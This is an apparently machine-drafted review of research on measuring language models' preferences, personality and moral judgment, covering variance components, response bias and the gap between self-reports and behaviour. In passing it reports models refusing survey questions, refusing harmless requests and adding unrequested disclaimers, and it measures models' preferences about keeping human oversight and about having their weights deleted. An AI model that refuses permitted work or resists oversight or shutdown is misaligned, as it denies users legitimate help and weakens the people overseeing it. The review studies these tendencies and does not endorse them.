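| model × outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7 |
| model × instrument × outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6 |
| residual (between repeats) | 0.3279 | 31.1 |

With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient is

$$G=\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+0.1963/5+0.3279/25}=\frac{0.0279}{0.0803}\approx 0.348$$

With one instrument and one repeat it is 0.0279/0.5521, or 0.051, so a study of that kind would reproduce about a twentieth of the variance in the profile it reports. The same formula predicts the coefficient for other designs:

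| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.051 | 0.096 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.210 | 0.348 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.347 | 0.516 | 0.549 |
| 40 | 0.680 | 0.810 | 0.830 |

Using ten instruments once each is as good as using five instruments five times each, and it takes 10 answers instead of 25. Using a single instrument ten times gives a coefficient of only 0.109. Psychologists conventionally want a coefficient of 0.80 before using a test to make decisions about an individual, which would take about 38 instruments with five repeats each.

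Hung's main result is that 87.6% of the "preference signal" that distinguishes one model from another depends on the instrument. This is the three-way component divided by the sum of the three-way and model-by-outcome components, 0.1963/(0.1963 + 0.0279). Together, these two components make up only 21% of the total variation. The remaining 12.4% of the signal is also the highest coefficient a single instrument could reach, however many times the experimenter repeated it.

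The ratio would be above zero even if every instrument measured the same thing, because the scores contain chance errors and some instruments are less precise than others. To estimate how high it would be, Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which one underlying profile per model determined the scores on all five instruments. The ratio averaged 0.278, was below 0.365 in 95% of the simulations, and never exceeded 0.442. The measured ratio of 0.876 is far above these values, so imprecise scoring can't explain it.

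### Which instruments agree

Hung also averaged the scores over all eight models and compared the profiles. Choosing between outcomes and predicting that choice gave almost the same profile (a correlation of 0.99), and the two points instruments agreed well (0.86). But the two pairs did not agree with each other, as forced choice had a correlation of 0.01 with the numerical points instrument and −0.29 with the verbal one.

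The negative figure may come from an error. Hung had to write the favourable wording for the verbal version because the original study had only an unfavourable one, and a mistake in the direction of the new wording could produce a negative correlation. The correlation near zero doesn't depend on that wording and may partly reflect a real difference between the questions. In a forced choice, the model compares two outcomes, while in the points instrument it compares an outcome with points it can't use for anything.

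The figure of 38 instruments is also less certain because instruments fall into families. The projection assumes that each new instrument differs from the others as much as the first five did on average. Thirty-eight variations on forced choice would give similar results without showing whether those results hold for any other method. If instruments in the same family also show similar differences between models, some of the small model-by-outcome component comes from that similarity, and even more instruments from new families would be needed.

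Differences between models were fairly stable for one outcome, whether the model would rather keep or lose human oversight. The variance was 0.154 between models, 0.047 for the interaction of model and instrument, and 0.223 between repeats, which gives a coefficient of 0.154/(0.154 + 0.047/5 + 0.223/25) = 0.894. The next highest coefficients were 0.769 for accepting criticism and 0.746 for the properties of a successor model. With a single instrument used once, the coefficient for human oversight would be only 0.36. Because 0.894 is the highest of fifteen estimates, it is probably somewhat too high and needs replication.

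Four outcomes for the model had a coefficient of zero: having its weights deleted, losing memory between conversations, having less computing power, and being able to leave a distressing conversation. The result for weights matters in practice because Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of retired models and to ask them about their preferences. But it doesn't show that models are indifferent to deletion, because the coefficient measures stable differences between models and would also be zero if all five had exactly the same preference.

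The study has other limits. Hung, an independent researcher, ran it during a research sprint and collected all the main data in 102 minutes, through one gateway and in one language. Each instrument had a single wording, so the results can't separate the effect of a format from that of its exact wording. The 87.6% figure stayed between 78% and 93% when Hung left out any one model or instrument, or the four outcomes for which the verbal scale fitted poorly. No single part of the data therefore produced the result, but this range is not a confidence interval for models in general.

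Coefficients based on a few models can be very uncertain. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied the same theory to safety scores from at most six models, varying the benchmark and the scaffold (the software that organizes a model's work). The coefficient was 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879. These data are compatible with safety scores that are almost no use for judging a model in other conditions, and with scores that are quite dependable.

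### Refusals as missing data

The analysis of variance in Hung's study needs a score in every cell of the design, and three of the eight models left some cells empty. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a usable answer in 63% of calls and refused in 18%. Hermes 3, Nous Research's version of Llama 3.1 70B, gave a usable answer in only 37% and often failed because it reached the length limit. Hung excluded both, along with Meta's own version of Llama 3.1 70B, so the main results describe only the five models that answered nearly everything.

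The instrument also affected how often models answered. Models gave usable answers to the direct question about exchange rates in 72% of calls, compared with 92% for the verbal points instrument. When Claude answered the exchange-rate question, it always gave zero, so there was no pattern across outcomes to analyse. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave zero 96% of the time but stayed in the analysis, so its standardized profile on that instrument depends on a few nonzero answers. This might have inflated the three-way component, but the 87.6% figure never fell below 81% when Hung dropped any one instrument.

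Leaving out refusals is safe only if they are unrelated to what the model would have answered. Researchers can check how much refusals could matter by filling in the missing answers in the ways that make the effect smallest and largest. Suppose a model judges 100 frauds by strangers, refuses 20 and recommends reporting in 60 of the other 80. It judges 100 frauds by friends, refuses 10 and recommends reporting in 45 of the other 90. Among the answered cases, friendship lowers reporting from 75% to 50%. With the refusals filled in, the rate could be from 60% to 80% for strangers and from 45% to 55% for friends, so friendship lowers reporting by between 5 and 35 percentage points.

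*Framing the Narrative* (2026) used this method to compare models' survey answers after they read biographies with a liberal or a conservative ideology. It also repeated the comparison using only the questions and profiles for which a model answered in both conditions. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the worst-case range for the effect of ideology ran from −0.045 to 1.146, so the effect could have been in either direction. This shows how much an estimate can depend on assuming that refusals are random, although worst-case ranges are deliberately pessimistic and most of this one is positive.

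Refusals can also make a model look more reliable than it is. A model that refuses every time shows no variation between repeats, which a careless analysis would record as perfect stability. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) avoids this by marking variation as undefined when a model gives fewer than two valid answers.

Missing and noisy answers also spoiled a comparison that could have shown where preferences come from. Hermes and Llama share base weights from the first stage of training and differ only in later training. Their profiles across the 15 outcomes had a correlation of just 0.05, which is consistent with later training determining these answers. But the Hermes profile had a correlation of at most 0.26 with any other model's, which suggests it was mostly noise. If two profiles had reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, their expected correlation would be only √(0.8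 × 0.1) = 0.28, even if the models had identical preferences. Hung accepts that the comparison is inconclusive.

### Why prompts matter in some studies and not in others

Other studies that split up variance this way give very different figures for the prompt. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 36% of the variance in the originality of models' ideas to the prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributes less than 0.5% to the prompt in a study of safety ratings. Both figures can be right, because the studies changed different things in the prompt and calculated shares of different totals.

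Changing a prompt's wording can also change the task, so Messing counts two prompts as variants only if they keep the same task, answer format, amount of reasoning and scoring. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four such variants, and all terms involving the prompt together explained 2.7% of the variance. A fifth version left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many replies ran on until the software cut them off. Counting those replies as wrong would have raised the prompt's share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

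In that example, the scoring rule made a change of format look like a loss of knowledge. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates and concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts arises this way. Rigid answer matching rejects correct replies that use unexpected words, and scoring by token probabilities can have a similar effect. This explains less about moral judgments, which have no answer key. If a model's answer changes from "report" to "don't report" when the question is reworded, more flexible matching won't remove the difference.

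Instructions about how to judge can legitimately have large effects on a model's answers. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026), models could choose a compromise or a new solution instead of either side of a dilemma. All twelve models did so less often when the prompt no longer told them to consider feasibility and conflict resolution. They were following different instructions, so the change isn't evidence that their judgments are unstable. It is less clear whether letting a model reason first changes the task. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) asked models for the highest tax they would pay in nine scenarios. Letting the model reason before naming a figure multiplied the answers of one Claude Haiku model by 2.8 and those of GPT-4o by 2.3.

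Changing the available answers can also change what a score measures. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared the values that 24 models expressed in answers to abstract questions with their choices in concrete scenarios. Allowing a neutral answer to the abstract questions raised the correlation between the two, because it filtered out weak preferences. Allowing a neutral answer in the scenarios brought the correlation close to zero or below, because many models repeatedly chose "Depends" or "Equal Preference". Findings differ on the direction of such effects. *GYROval* cites one study in which forced choices looked almost random after correction for the order and labels of the options, and another in which cultural differences became clearer without fixed options.

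### Average effects and interactions

A small share of variance attributed to the prompt may reflect only its average effect. In Messing's safety study, three language models judged whether 141 replies were safe. The choice of judge explained 43.8% of the variance, and the interaction between judge and reply explained another 16.7%. The prompt's average effect was close to zero, but its interaction with the judge explained 12.4%. Changing the wording made some judges stricter and others more lenient. These shifts cancelled out on average but would matter to anyone using a single judge.

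Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found the same pattern when 16 models rated transcripts of primary school mathematics lessons. They measured each rating's squared distance from the learning gains of the teacher's pupils, after putting both on a common scale. The prompt alone explained about 2% of the variation in this error and the model alone about 7%, so Hardy and Kim conclude that changing either is unlikely to improve the ratings much. But the combination of model, prompt and transcript explained 14%, so a new prompt changes which lessons a model misjudges. The 2% is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%, probably because the study compared few kinds of prompt. It also doesn't show how much prompts change the ratings themselves, because a prompt that moved a rating from too high to equally too low would leave the error unchanged.

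Personas raise a similar problem. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) had models play police officers with different backgrounds and temperaments and choose how to act in difficult situations. The scenario explained 38.9% of the variance and the persona 3.8%. The 3.8% is a lower limit on the influence of personas, because the remaining 57.3% includes any effects that a persona has only in some scenarios. For example, an officer written as cautious might hold back in an emergency but act like the other officers when filing a report, and the average over scenarios would show little of this difference.

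A better design can narrow down the sources of unexplained variance. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) had two language models rewrite complaints in the voices of different personas, then measured how likely a decision model was to award money. Persona effects that appeared in both sets of rewrites explained 1.6% of the variance among versions of the same complaint, while the choice of rewriting model explained 47%. Another 39% depended on the combination of complaint, persona and rewriting model, and came mostly from differences in phrasing. With only one set of rewrites, all of that 39% could have looked like an effect of persona.

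The prompt's share also depends on which total variation it is measured against. In the creativity study, the prompt explained 36% of the variation in originality. For fluency, the number of ideas a model produces, differences between models explained 51% and variation between runs of the same model explained 34%, which leaves at most 15% for the same ten prompts. Studies that run each prompt only once can't separate its effect from ordinary variation between runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how harmless changes to questions affect benchmark performance, therefore describes its share for prompts as an upper limit.

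Averaging also changes each source's share of the variance. Messing's percentages describe the variance of an average over many replies, in which variation between repeats has almost disappeared. In Hung's data, repeats account for 59% of the variance in a model's profile if each question is asked once through one instrument (0.3279/0.5521), but only 16% after averaging over five instruments and five repeats. Percentages for "noise" or "prompt" are comparable across studies only if they refer to the same kind of score.

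### The level of a score and the order of cases

Hung's standardization removed differences in how high models scored overall, but these differences can matter most. In *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, Lin (2026) combined 11 open models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 "raters". Each rated the same 189 interviews for eight symptoms of depression. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, while stable differences between the people interviewed explained only 10.5%. The interaction between model and answer format explained another 15.8%.

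For such a task, generalisability theory offers a second coefficient, called dependability:

$$\Phi=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{person}}+\sigma^2_{\Delta}}$$

Here σ²_Δ includes every other source of variance, each divided by the number of conditions averaged. Unlike *G*, Φ counts a rater's general strictness as error. This is appropriate when a clinic refers everyone above a fixed score for further assessment, because the clinic will refer more people if the rater adds three points to every score. With a single rater, Φ was 0.11, and averaging over 11 models, five instructions and three answer formats raised it only to 0.53.

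Two of the models ranked people almost equally well, but in their typical versions one would flag 24 people out of 100 and the other would flag 80. Recalibrating the raters with questionnaire results from 40 participants reduced the share of decisions they disagreed on from 40% to 20%. They still disagreed on the remaining 20% because they also ranked people differently.

Lin's results also show that a prompt's effect depends on what it changes. Telling the model that it was an experienced psychiatrist changed about 7% of decisions. Changing the rule for judging, by telling it to count only symptoms that the person explicitly reported, lowered the typical share of people flagged by 27 percentage points. Reversing the answer letters, so that "A" meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", moved that share by a median of 21 points, which no clinical rule can justify. All the models had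 at most 21 billion parameters and had to answer without reasoning, so larger models in normal use may be less sensitive to the letters.

### How a larger sample can mislead

Researchers who use one prompt often report a confidence interval that reflects only the number of cases. Suppose a model recommends reporting the fraud in about half of all fraud cases, and that this rate varies across wordings with a standard deviation of three points. With 100 cases and one wording, the usual standard error is 5 points, and a nominal 95% interval contains the average rate over all wordings about 91% of the time. With 10,000 cases, the usual standard error falls to 0.5 points, but the variation from wording stays the same, so the interval contains that average only about 25% of the time.

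Messing found this effect in comparisons between models' answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. With 100 comparisons, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average over three judges and five prompts about as often as they should. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time.

Researchers can address this by running a small crossed pilot study, estimating the variance components and spending the remaining budget on whichever contributes the most variance. In the safety study, using three prompts and three judges instead of one of each would reduce the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts and eight repeats with the same three judges would reduce it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost. But averaging is useful only if the instruments measure the same thing. If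 forced choice and the verbal points instrument really order outcomes in nearly unrelated ways, their average may not describe any preference the model has.

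## Whether questionnaires written for people work on models

When psychologists average a person's answers to a questionnaire, they assume the answers all reflect a latent trait, a characteristic such as extraversion that nobody can observe directly. Researchers now give such questionnaires to language models and report the scores as the models' personality, values or prejudices.

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, write the answer to item *i* as

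$$X_i=\alpha_i+\lambda_i\,\xi+\varepsilon_i$$

Here ξ is the trait, α is the typical answer of someone with an average level of it, and ε is error. The loading λ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait.

Suppose the trait is willingness to report wrongdoing, measured in standard deviations from the average. One item reads "I would report a colleague who cheats clients", with answers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If α is 3 and λ is 0.8, people two standard deviations above average will answer 3 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6 on average. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a single answer reveals little about one person. Averaging 16 such items reduces the error's standard deviation to 0.25, provided the errors are independent. A habit of agreeing with everything makes them dependent, because it pushes all 16 answers the same way.

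Researchers use factor analysis to estimate the loadings from the correlations between answers. Items that reflect the same trait should correlate, and items that reflect unrelated traits should not.

A score means the same thing in two groups only if the questionnaire has measurement invariance. Respondents with the same level of the trait must then give the same distribution of answers, whichever group *g* they belong to:

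$$F(X\mid \xi=y,\,g)=F(X\mid \xi=y)$$

Metric invariance is weaker and requires only equal loadings. If one group agrees half a point more with every item at the same level of the trait, the loadings can still be equal, but the difference between the groups' averages will be off by half a point.

### Agreeing with two opposite statements

A careful questionnaire also contains reversed items, such as "I would keep quiet about a colleague who cheats clients". Researchers subtract the answers to these items from 6, so that a high number always means more willingness to report. Someone determined to report answers 5 and 1, which become 5 and 5. A respondent that strongly agrees with both statements answers 5 and 5, which become 5 and 1. Its average is 3, the same as that of an undecided person who answers 3 to both. The respondent that agrees with everything would score 5 on the first item alone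 and 1 on the second alone, so its score depends on which items the questionnaire includes.

Psychologists call this habit acquiescence. People have it too, and Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for its effect in surveys. Reversed items can't detect social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. A respondent that picks whichever answer looks honest will agree with the first statement and disagree with the second, whatever it would do in practice.

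A model can also look human because its scores are middling. Sühr and colleagues' 2026 paper cites a sample of people whose average scores on five personality traits ranged from 2.89 to 3.66. A model that gives the same answer to every item on a balanced questionnaire scores about 3 on every trait, so scoring close to the human average is poor evidence of a human-like personality.

### The missing five factors

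Most personality questionnaires measure the "Big Five": openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether this structure carries over to models. It compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with over a million people on 50 items. It measured agree bias as the average score on positively worded items minus the average on reversed items, after recoding the reversed ones. This is close to zero for the average person and 4 for a respondent who strongly agrees with everything. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but still within the human range, and the other two models scored 1.5.

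The models also filled in a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 different characters. In human data, the items form five groups, and reversed items have loadings of the opposite sign. None of the models reproduced this pattern. But a common measure of reliability gave no warning. In its simplest form, Cronbach's alpha is

$$\alpha_C=\frac{k\bar r}{1+(k-1)\bar r}$$

where *k* is the number of items and *r̄* is their average correlation. Twelve items with an average correlation of 0.36 have an alpha of 0.87, the value for people on this questionnaire. In one setting, Llama 2 reached 0.94 and GPT-4 reached 0.92. Alpha rises when items correlate for any reason, so it can't show that a shared trait is the reason.

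Human answers don't fit the simplest version of the theory either. When researchers divide each trait into three narrower ones, human answers come close to the usual standard of fit. When the questionnaire's developers also added a factor for acquiescence, human answers met the standard or very nearly did. Sühr and colleagues tried this version on the models' answers, but the estimation failed to reach a solution.

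### Bias and trait in 56 models

Those three models are now old, but Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, found a similar problem in 56 models, including GPT-5.4. They used 29 instruments, by which they mean scales or tasks that each measure one trait. Five measured the Big Five and 24 concerned risk. They added a term for response bias to the equation for an answer:

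$$x_{ij}=m+k_j(\theta_i-m)+b_i+\varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the trait, and *k* is +1 for an ordinary ("forward") item and −1 for a reversed one. The bias *b* shifts answers to both kinds of item in the same direction. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model with a trait of 4 and a bias of 0.5 will average 4.5 on forward items and 2.5 on reversed ones. Adding half the difference between these averages to the midpoint gives the trait (3 + 1 = 4), and subtracting the midpoint from their mean gives the bias (3.5 − 3 = 0.5).

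The same equation gives a test for a group of respondents. If they differ mostly in the trait, those with high averages on the forward items should have low averages on the reversed ones. For the five traits, the correlations between the two averages were between −0.69 and −0.82 among 20,993 people, but between +0.61 and +0.81 among the 56 models. Models that agreed more with statements such as "I worry about things" also tended to agree more with "I keep my cool".

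If ρ is this correlation, the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2+\sigma_b^2}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

This gives shares of 81–90% for models and 9–16% for people. The shares are another way of stating the correlations, so they aren't independent evidence. They also describe differences between models, not the content of any one answer. If all 56 models were equally extraverted, the share for extraversion would be 100% even if their biases were small. Five of the models answered every item with the same number. Without them, the correlations were 0.55–0.74, which corresponds to shares of 78–87%.

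The evidence is strongest for open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, which made up 46 of the 56 models. The ten proprietary models had less bias than the open ones. Their median bias matched the human median on agreeableness and conscientiousness but was about twice as high on openness and extraversion. Ten models are too few to estimate the correlations separately for this group.

Across all 29 instruments, models seemed less consistent when a higher proportion of items was reversed. The correlation between that proportion and the average correlation among an instrument's items was −0.95 in models, compared with −0.41 in people. Where nearly all items pointed the same way, alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96. Where half were reversed, the average correlation among items fell to about zero. Bias makes items worded in the same direction correlate positively and, after recoding, makes items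 worded in opposite directions correlate negatively. With half reversed, these two effects nearly cancel, leaving mostly the effect of the trait, and Meyer and colleagues found almost no such effect.

Choice tasks have the same weakness. If the riskier lottery is always option B, a model that tends to pick B will appear risk-seeking. The researchers found that some models favored the high end of the scale and others the low end, so a general tendency to agree with users can't explain the biases.

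### When "yes" doesn't mean agreement

Many reversed items contain a negation, which can make a "yes" or "no" ambiguous. An English speaker who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either word. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, Huang, Lu and Cai (2026) measured how often this ambiguity misleads researchers. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages to questions about up to 105 short moral stories. For many replies, they compared the opening word with the judgment expressed by the whole sentence, as classified by another model.

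The two readings disagreed in 3.3% of replies to plain questions, such as "Was what Finn did wrong?", and in 31.3% of replies to negative ones, such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" When stronger judges checked a sample of these conflicts, they supported the sentence reading in 93–96% of those after negative questions but only about half of those after plain ones, so the 3.3% partly reflects classifier mistakes. The models' judgments had changed little, as scores based on the sentences in replies to negative questions had a median correlation of 0.94 with scores from freely written replies to the same stories.

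But negation can't explain the result for the 56 models. When Meyer and colleagues left out reversed personality items that contained a negation, the correlations barely changed.

On plain questions, answers were biased towards "no" for every combination of model and language. The share of replies judging an act wrong was on average 22 percentage points lower when the question was "Was it wrong?" than when it was "Was it right?", or the equivalent for another pair of opposites. Scores averaged over both wordings were similar across most question formats, with median correlations of at least 0.90. These correlations are high partly because the stories range from harmless acts to clear violations.

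Huang and colleagues then subtracted the average judgment of all the models from each story's score to isolate what was distinctive about each model. When the models chose between two labelled statements, 39 of the 48 combinations of model and language most resembled the same model in another language, compared with about five expected by chance. With freely written sentences, only 15 did. Models can therefore have recognizable patterns of judgment about concrete cases, even though the differences in their answers to personality items come mostly from bias.

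### Whether scores predict behaviour

Even a score free of acquiescence is useless if it doesn't predict what a model does. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models' scores on established scales of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in related tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

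The scales related to each other roughly as theory predicts. For example, sexism and racism scores had a correlation of 0.47, but with only 17 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.78. Correlations between scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best and often negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on the sexism scale, but its reference letters for women used many words such as "warm", which research links to discrimination in hiring. In the racism test, larger models in a family tended to score lower on the scale but show more bias in their housing recommendations.

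Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers behaviour learned in safety training, while a request for a letter doesn't. This social-desirability bias would explain why the scores look better than the behaviour. But each construct had only one behavioural task, and a count of stereotyped words is a narrow measure of sexism. The scale didn't predict this behaviour, but it might predict other sexist behaviour.

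Another possible explanation is that questionnaires written for people cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this by writing 300 items about things models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unrequested disclaimers. Each of 25 models answered every item 30 times. Factor analysis produced five stable factors, with alphas of at least 0.93. The models also replied to 20 ordinary user requests, five times each, and 151 people rated a sample of the 2,500 replies on the same five factors.

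| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | −0.21 to 0.46 |
| deference (withholds judgment) | −0.10 | −0.54 to 0.23 |
| guardedness (refuses, cautious) | −0.14 | −0.49 to 0.16 |
| boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.33 to 0.47 |
| verbosity (disclaimers, preambles) | 0.40 | −0.18 to 0.70 |
| average | 0.09 | −0.07 to 0.18 |

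The human ratings of verbosity had a reliability of only 0.31, so even a perfect questionnaire would correlate with them at only about √0.31 = 0.56. The observed correlation was 0.40, which is 71% of that. The ratings of guardedness were twice as reliable, but self-reports still didn't track them. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded. The interval for the average across the five traits is narrow enough to rule out a moderate relationship overall, but the intervals for single traits are too wide to rule one out for any particular trait.

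When three language models rated the replies instead, self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with their ratings, compared with 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was barely significant, and Contreras didn't correct for the number of traits tested. If the difference holds up, a researcher who checked a questionnaire only against other models' ratings could conclude that it works even if its scores only weakly match people's ratings.

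The gap may also come from the question format. In the same study, how the models ranked on statements rated from 1 to 5 was unrelated to how they ranked on multiple-choice scenarios about the same tendencies (an average correlation of −0.07). *GYROval* cites a similar result for open models, whose answers to a values questionnaire had a median correlation of 0.04 with how they completed descriptions of situations.

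### Abandon, repair or rebuild

Sühr and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers should stop giving models tests written for humans. In their view, a model's score on a personality questionnaire isn't evidence that it has the trait until someone shows that the questionnaire measures the same trait in models as in people. Some items, such as "I like to go to parties", only make sense for someone with a body and a social life.

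Meyer and colleagues are more open to correcting these questionnaires. They recommend using equal numbers of forward and reversed items, or statistical models that estimate the bias separately. They also propose reversing the answer scale for half the items, which would take less work than writing new ones, but nobody has tested this. Balancing isn't always possible, however. In *GYROval*, models choose between two legitimate courses of action. Neither option negates the other, so the items have no reversed version.

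Balanced items also do not remove social desirability bias. Contreras cites Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that models shifted towards socially desirable answers by up to 1.2 standard deviations as they saw more items of a personality test. They found a larger shift in more capable models. Balancing items may therefore correct bias better in small models than in large ones.

Writing new items for models is not enough either. Contreras's items described things that models really do, but the models' answers still barely predicted their replies. The weakness that both kinds of questionnaire share seems to be that they ask a model to describe itself. Jung and colleagues therefore recommend keeping psychological theory as a guide to what to test, but measuring it with tasks close to real use.

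Some evidence supports using human questionnaires on models. Contreras reports that Serapio-García and colleagues (2025) found that the largest models' scores agreed well with established measures, and that instructing a model to take on a personality changed its later writing as expected. These findings support using a questionnaire to check whether a model follows a description of a character, but they don't show that it can measure differences between models without such instructions, which Meyer and colleagues tested.

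Defenders of human tests can also object that strict invariance often fails between groups of people. *GYROval* cites Welzel and others, who consider strict invariance too demanding for comparing cultures, and Meuleman and colleagues, who reply that ignoring violations distorts the conclusions. Sokolov found, for example, that only the questions about reproductive choice in Welzel's own index of emancipative values were comparable across countries.

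The objection is right that a failure of strict invariance alone is not enough reason to reject a test for models. But the failure in models is much larger than a shift of half a point between two countries, since the correlation between forward and reversed items has the opposite sign from the one in people. Invariance also matters mainly for comparisons with people. A researcher who only wants to know which of two models will refuse more requests could use a scale that measures something different in people, as long as it predicts refusals. The lack of correlation with behaviour is therefore a more serious problem than the absence of the five factors.

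### Too little and too much of a trait

Item response models offer a way to infer a trait from what a model does instead of how it describes itself. In the standard version, the probability that a respondent with ability θ succeeds on an item with difficulty *b* is

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

where *a*, like a loading, sets how sharply the item separates high from low ability. If *a* is 2, a model with an ability of 1 succeeds 88% of the time on an item of difficulty 0 and 50% of the time on one of difficulty 1. Because the formula takes difficulty into account, it can compare models that answered different items.

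More ability never lowers the chance of success in this formula. That suits arithmetic but not caution, because a model can be too reckless for a task or too timid. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, therefore give each item a lower limit *l* and an upper limit *u*. With σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ), the probability becomes

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(u-\theta)\big)$$

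where *A* scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle of the band. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, $15. A very risk-averse model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500. The limits for risk aversion in this item are −3 and 1. If *a* is 1.65, success is certain at −1, has a probability of about 54% at either limit, and falls to 4% at 3.

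The same idea applies to the fraud cases. Suppose a model should report a large, documented fraud but not a small, rumoured one. A model that always reports and one that never does will both have a 50% success rate on these cases, but the two-sided formula places them at opposite ends of the trait.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had GPT-4.1 set the limits for each item by following written rules, then instructed twelve models to show a trait at levels from −3 to +3. The traits included risk aversion and a readiness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge. For most combinations of model and trait, the measured level correlated with the instructed level at 0.9 or higher. Nemotron's introversion was an exception, at 0.12. These results show that the method can detect tendencies produced by instructions, but they are weaker evidence that models have stable tendencies without instructions.

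The researchers also used the traits to predict which questions a model would answer correctly on six existing benchmarks. They measured the probability that the predictor ranked a correctly answered question above a wrongly answered one. When the predictor used each question's demands on these traits as well as on ability, this probability rose by 1.9 percentage points on benchmarks it hadn't seen. For new questions from benchmarks it had seen, the gain was 0.15 points and not statistically significant.

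The questions in all these tasks had correct answers, which determined the limits. A moral case has no answer key, so someone must first decide how much evidence justifies reporting a colleague. People who disagree about that will set different limits and may reach different conclusions about whether the same model reports too readily.

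## The reasons a model gives and the causes of its judgment

In questionnaires, a model describes itself in general, but users more often ask it to explain a single judgment. When the employee asks why she should report her colleague, the model may answer that documents prove the false billing, but this doesn't show that the documents affected its verdict. A model can recognize that documents are stronger evidence than a rumour and still give the same verdict for both. Its verdict can also depend strongly on whether the colleague is a friend, even if its explanation never mentions the friendship. Researchers therefore test recognition by asking the model about a consideration directly, influence by changing the consideration and comparing verdicts, and citation by checking whether the explanation mentions it.

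### Recognition without influence

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, measured recognition and influence separately in 13 models. In their scenarios, two sources disagree about a fact, such as where an object is. One source was right in 7 of its 8 earlier reports and the other in 4 of 8, which is no better than guessing between two options. In one request, the model says which source has the better record. In a separate request, it decides which source's claim to support. The researchers then swap the two records and leave everything else as it was. If one source supports state A and the other supports state B, the influence of the records is

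$$\Delta = P(B \mid \text{B's source has the better record}) - P(B \mid \text{A's source has the better record})$$

A model that always follows the better record scores 100 points, and one that ignores the records scores 0. The table gives results for seven of the models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last three columns show the effects of other features, in points. For order in the text, the table shows only the size of the effect, not its direction.

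| Model | Recognizes the better record (%) | Swapping the records | Independent evidence | Time of the event | Order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100 | 88 | 27 | 87 | 1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100 | 73 | 18 | 58 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99 | 33 | 55 | 25 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100 | 6 | 70 | 68 | 14 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99 | 1 | 9 | 52 | 44 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 100 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 8 |

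All seven models almost always identify the better record, yet the effect of swapping the records ranges from nothing to a complete reversal. Occasional errors in identifying it don't explain the low scores. When Zhang and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which Qwen3.5-27B had identified the better source both times, the effect of the swap was still 0.7 points.

The study doesn't score any of these choices as right or wrong, because the scenarios leave the disputed fact unresolved. But a score near zero is hard to defend. If a source has done no better than chance, its claim carries little information, so a model should choose the source with the better record unless something else favours the other one. Eight earlier reports are a small sample, which justifies less confidence in the better source but doesn't justify ignoring its record.

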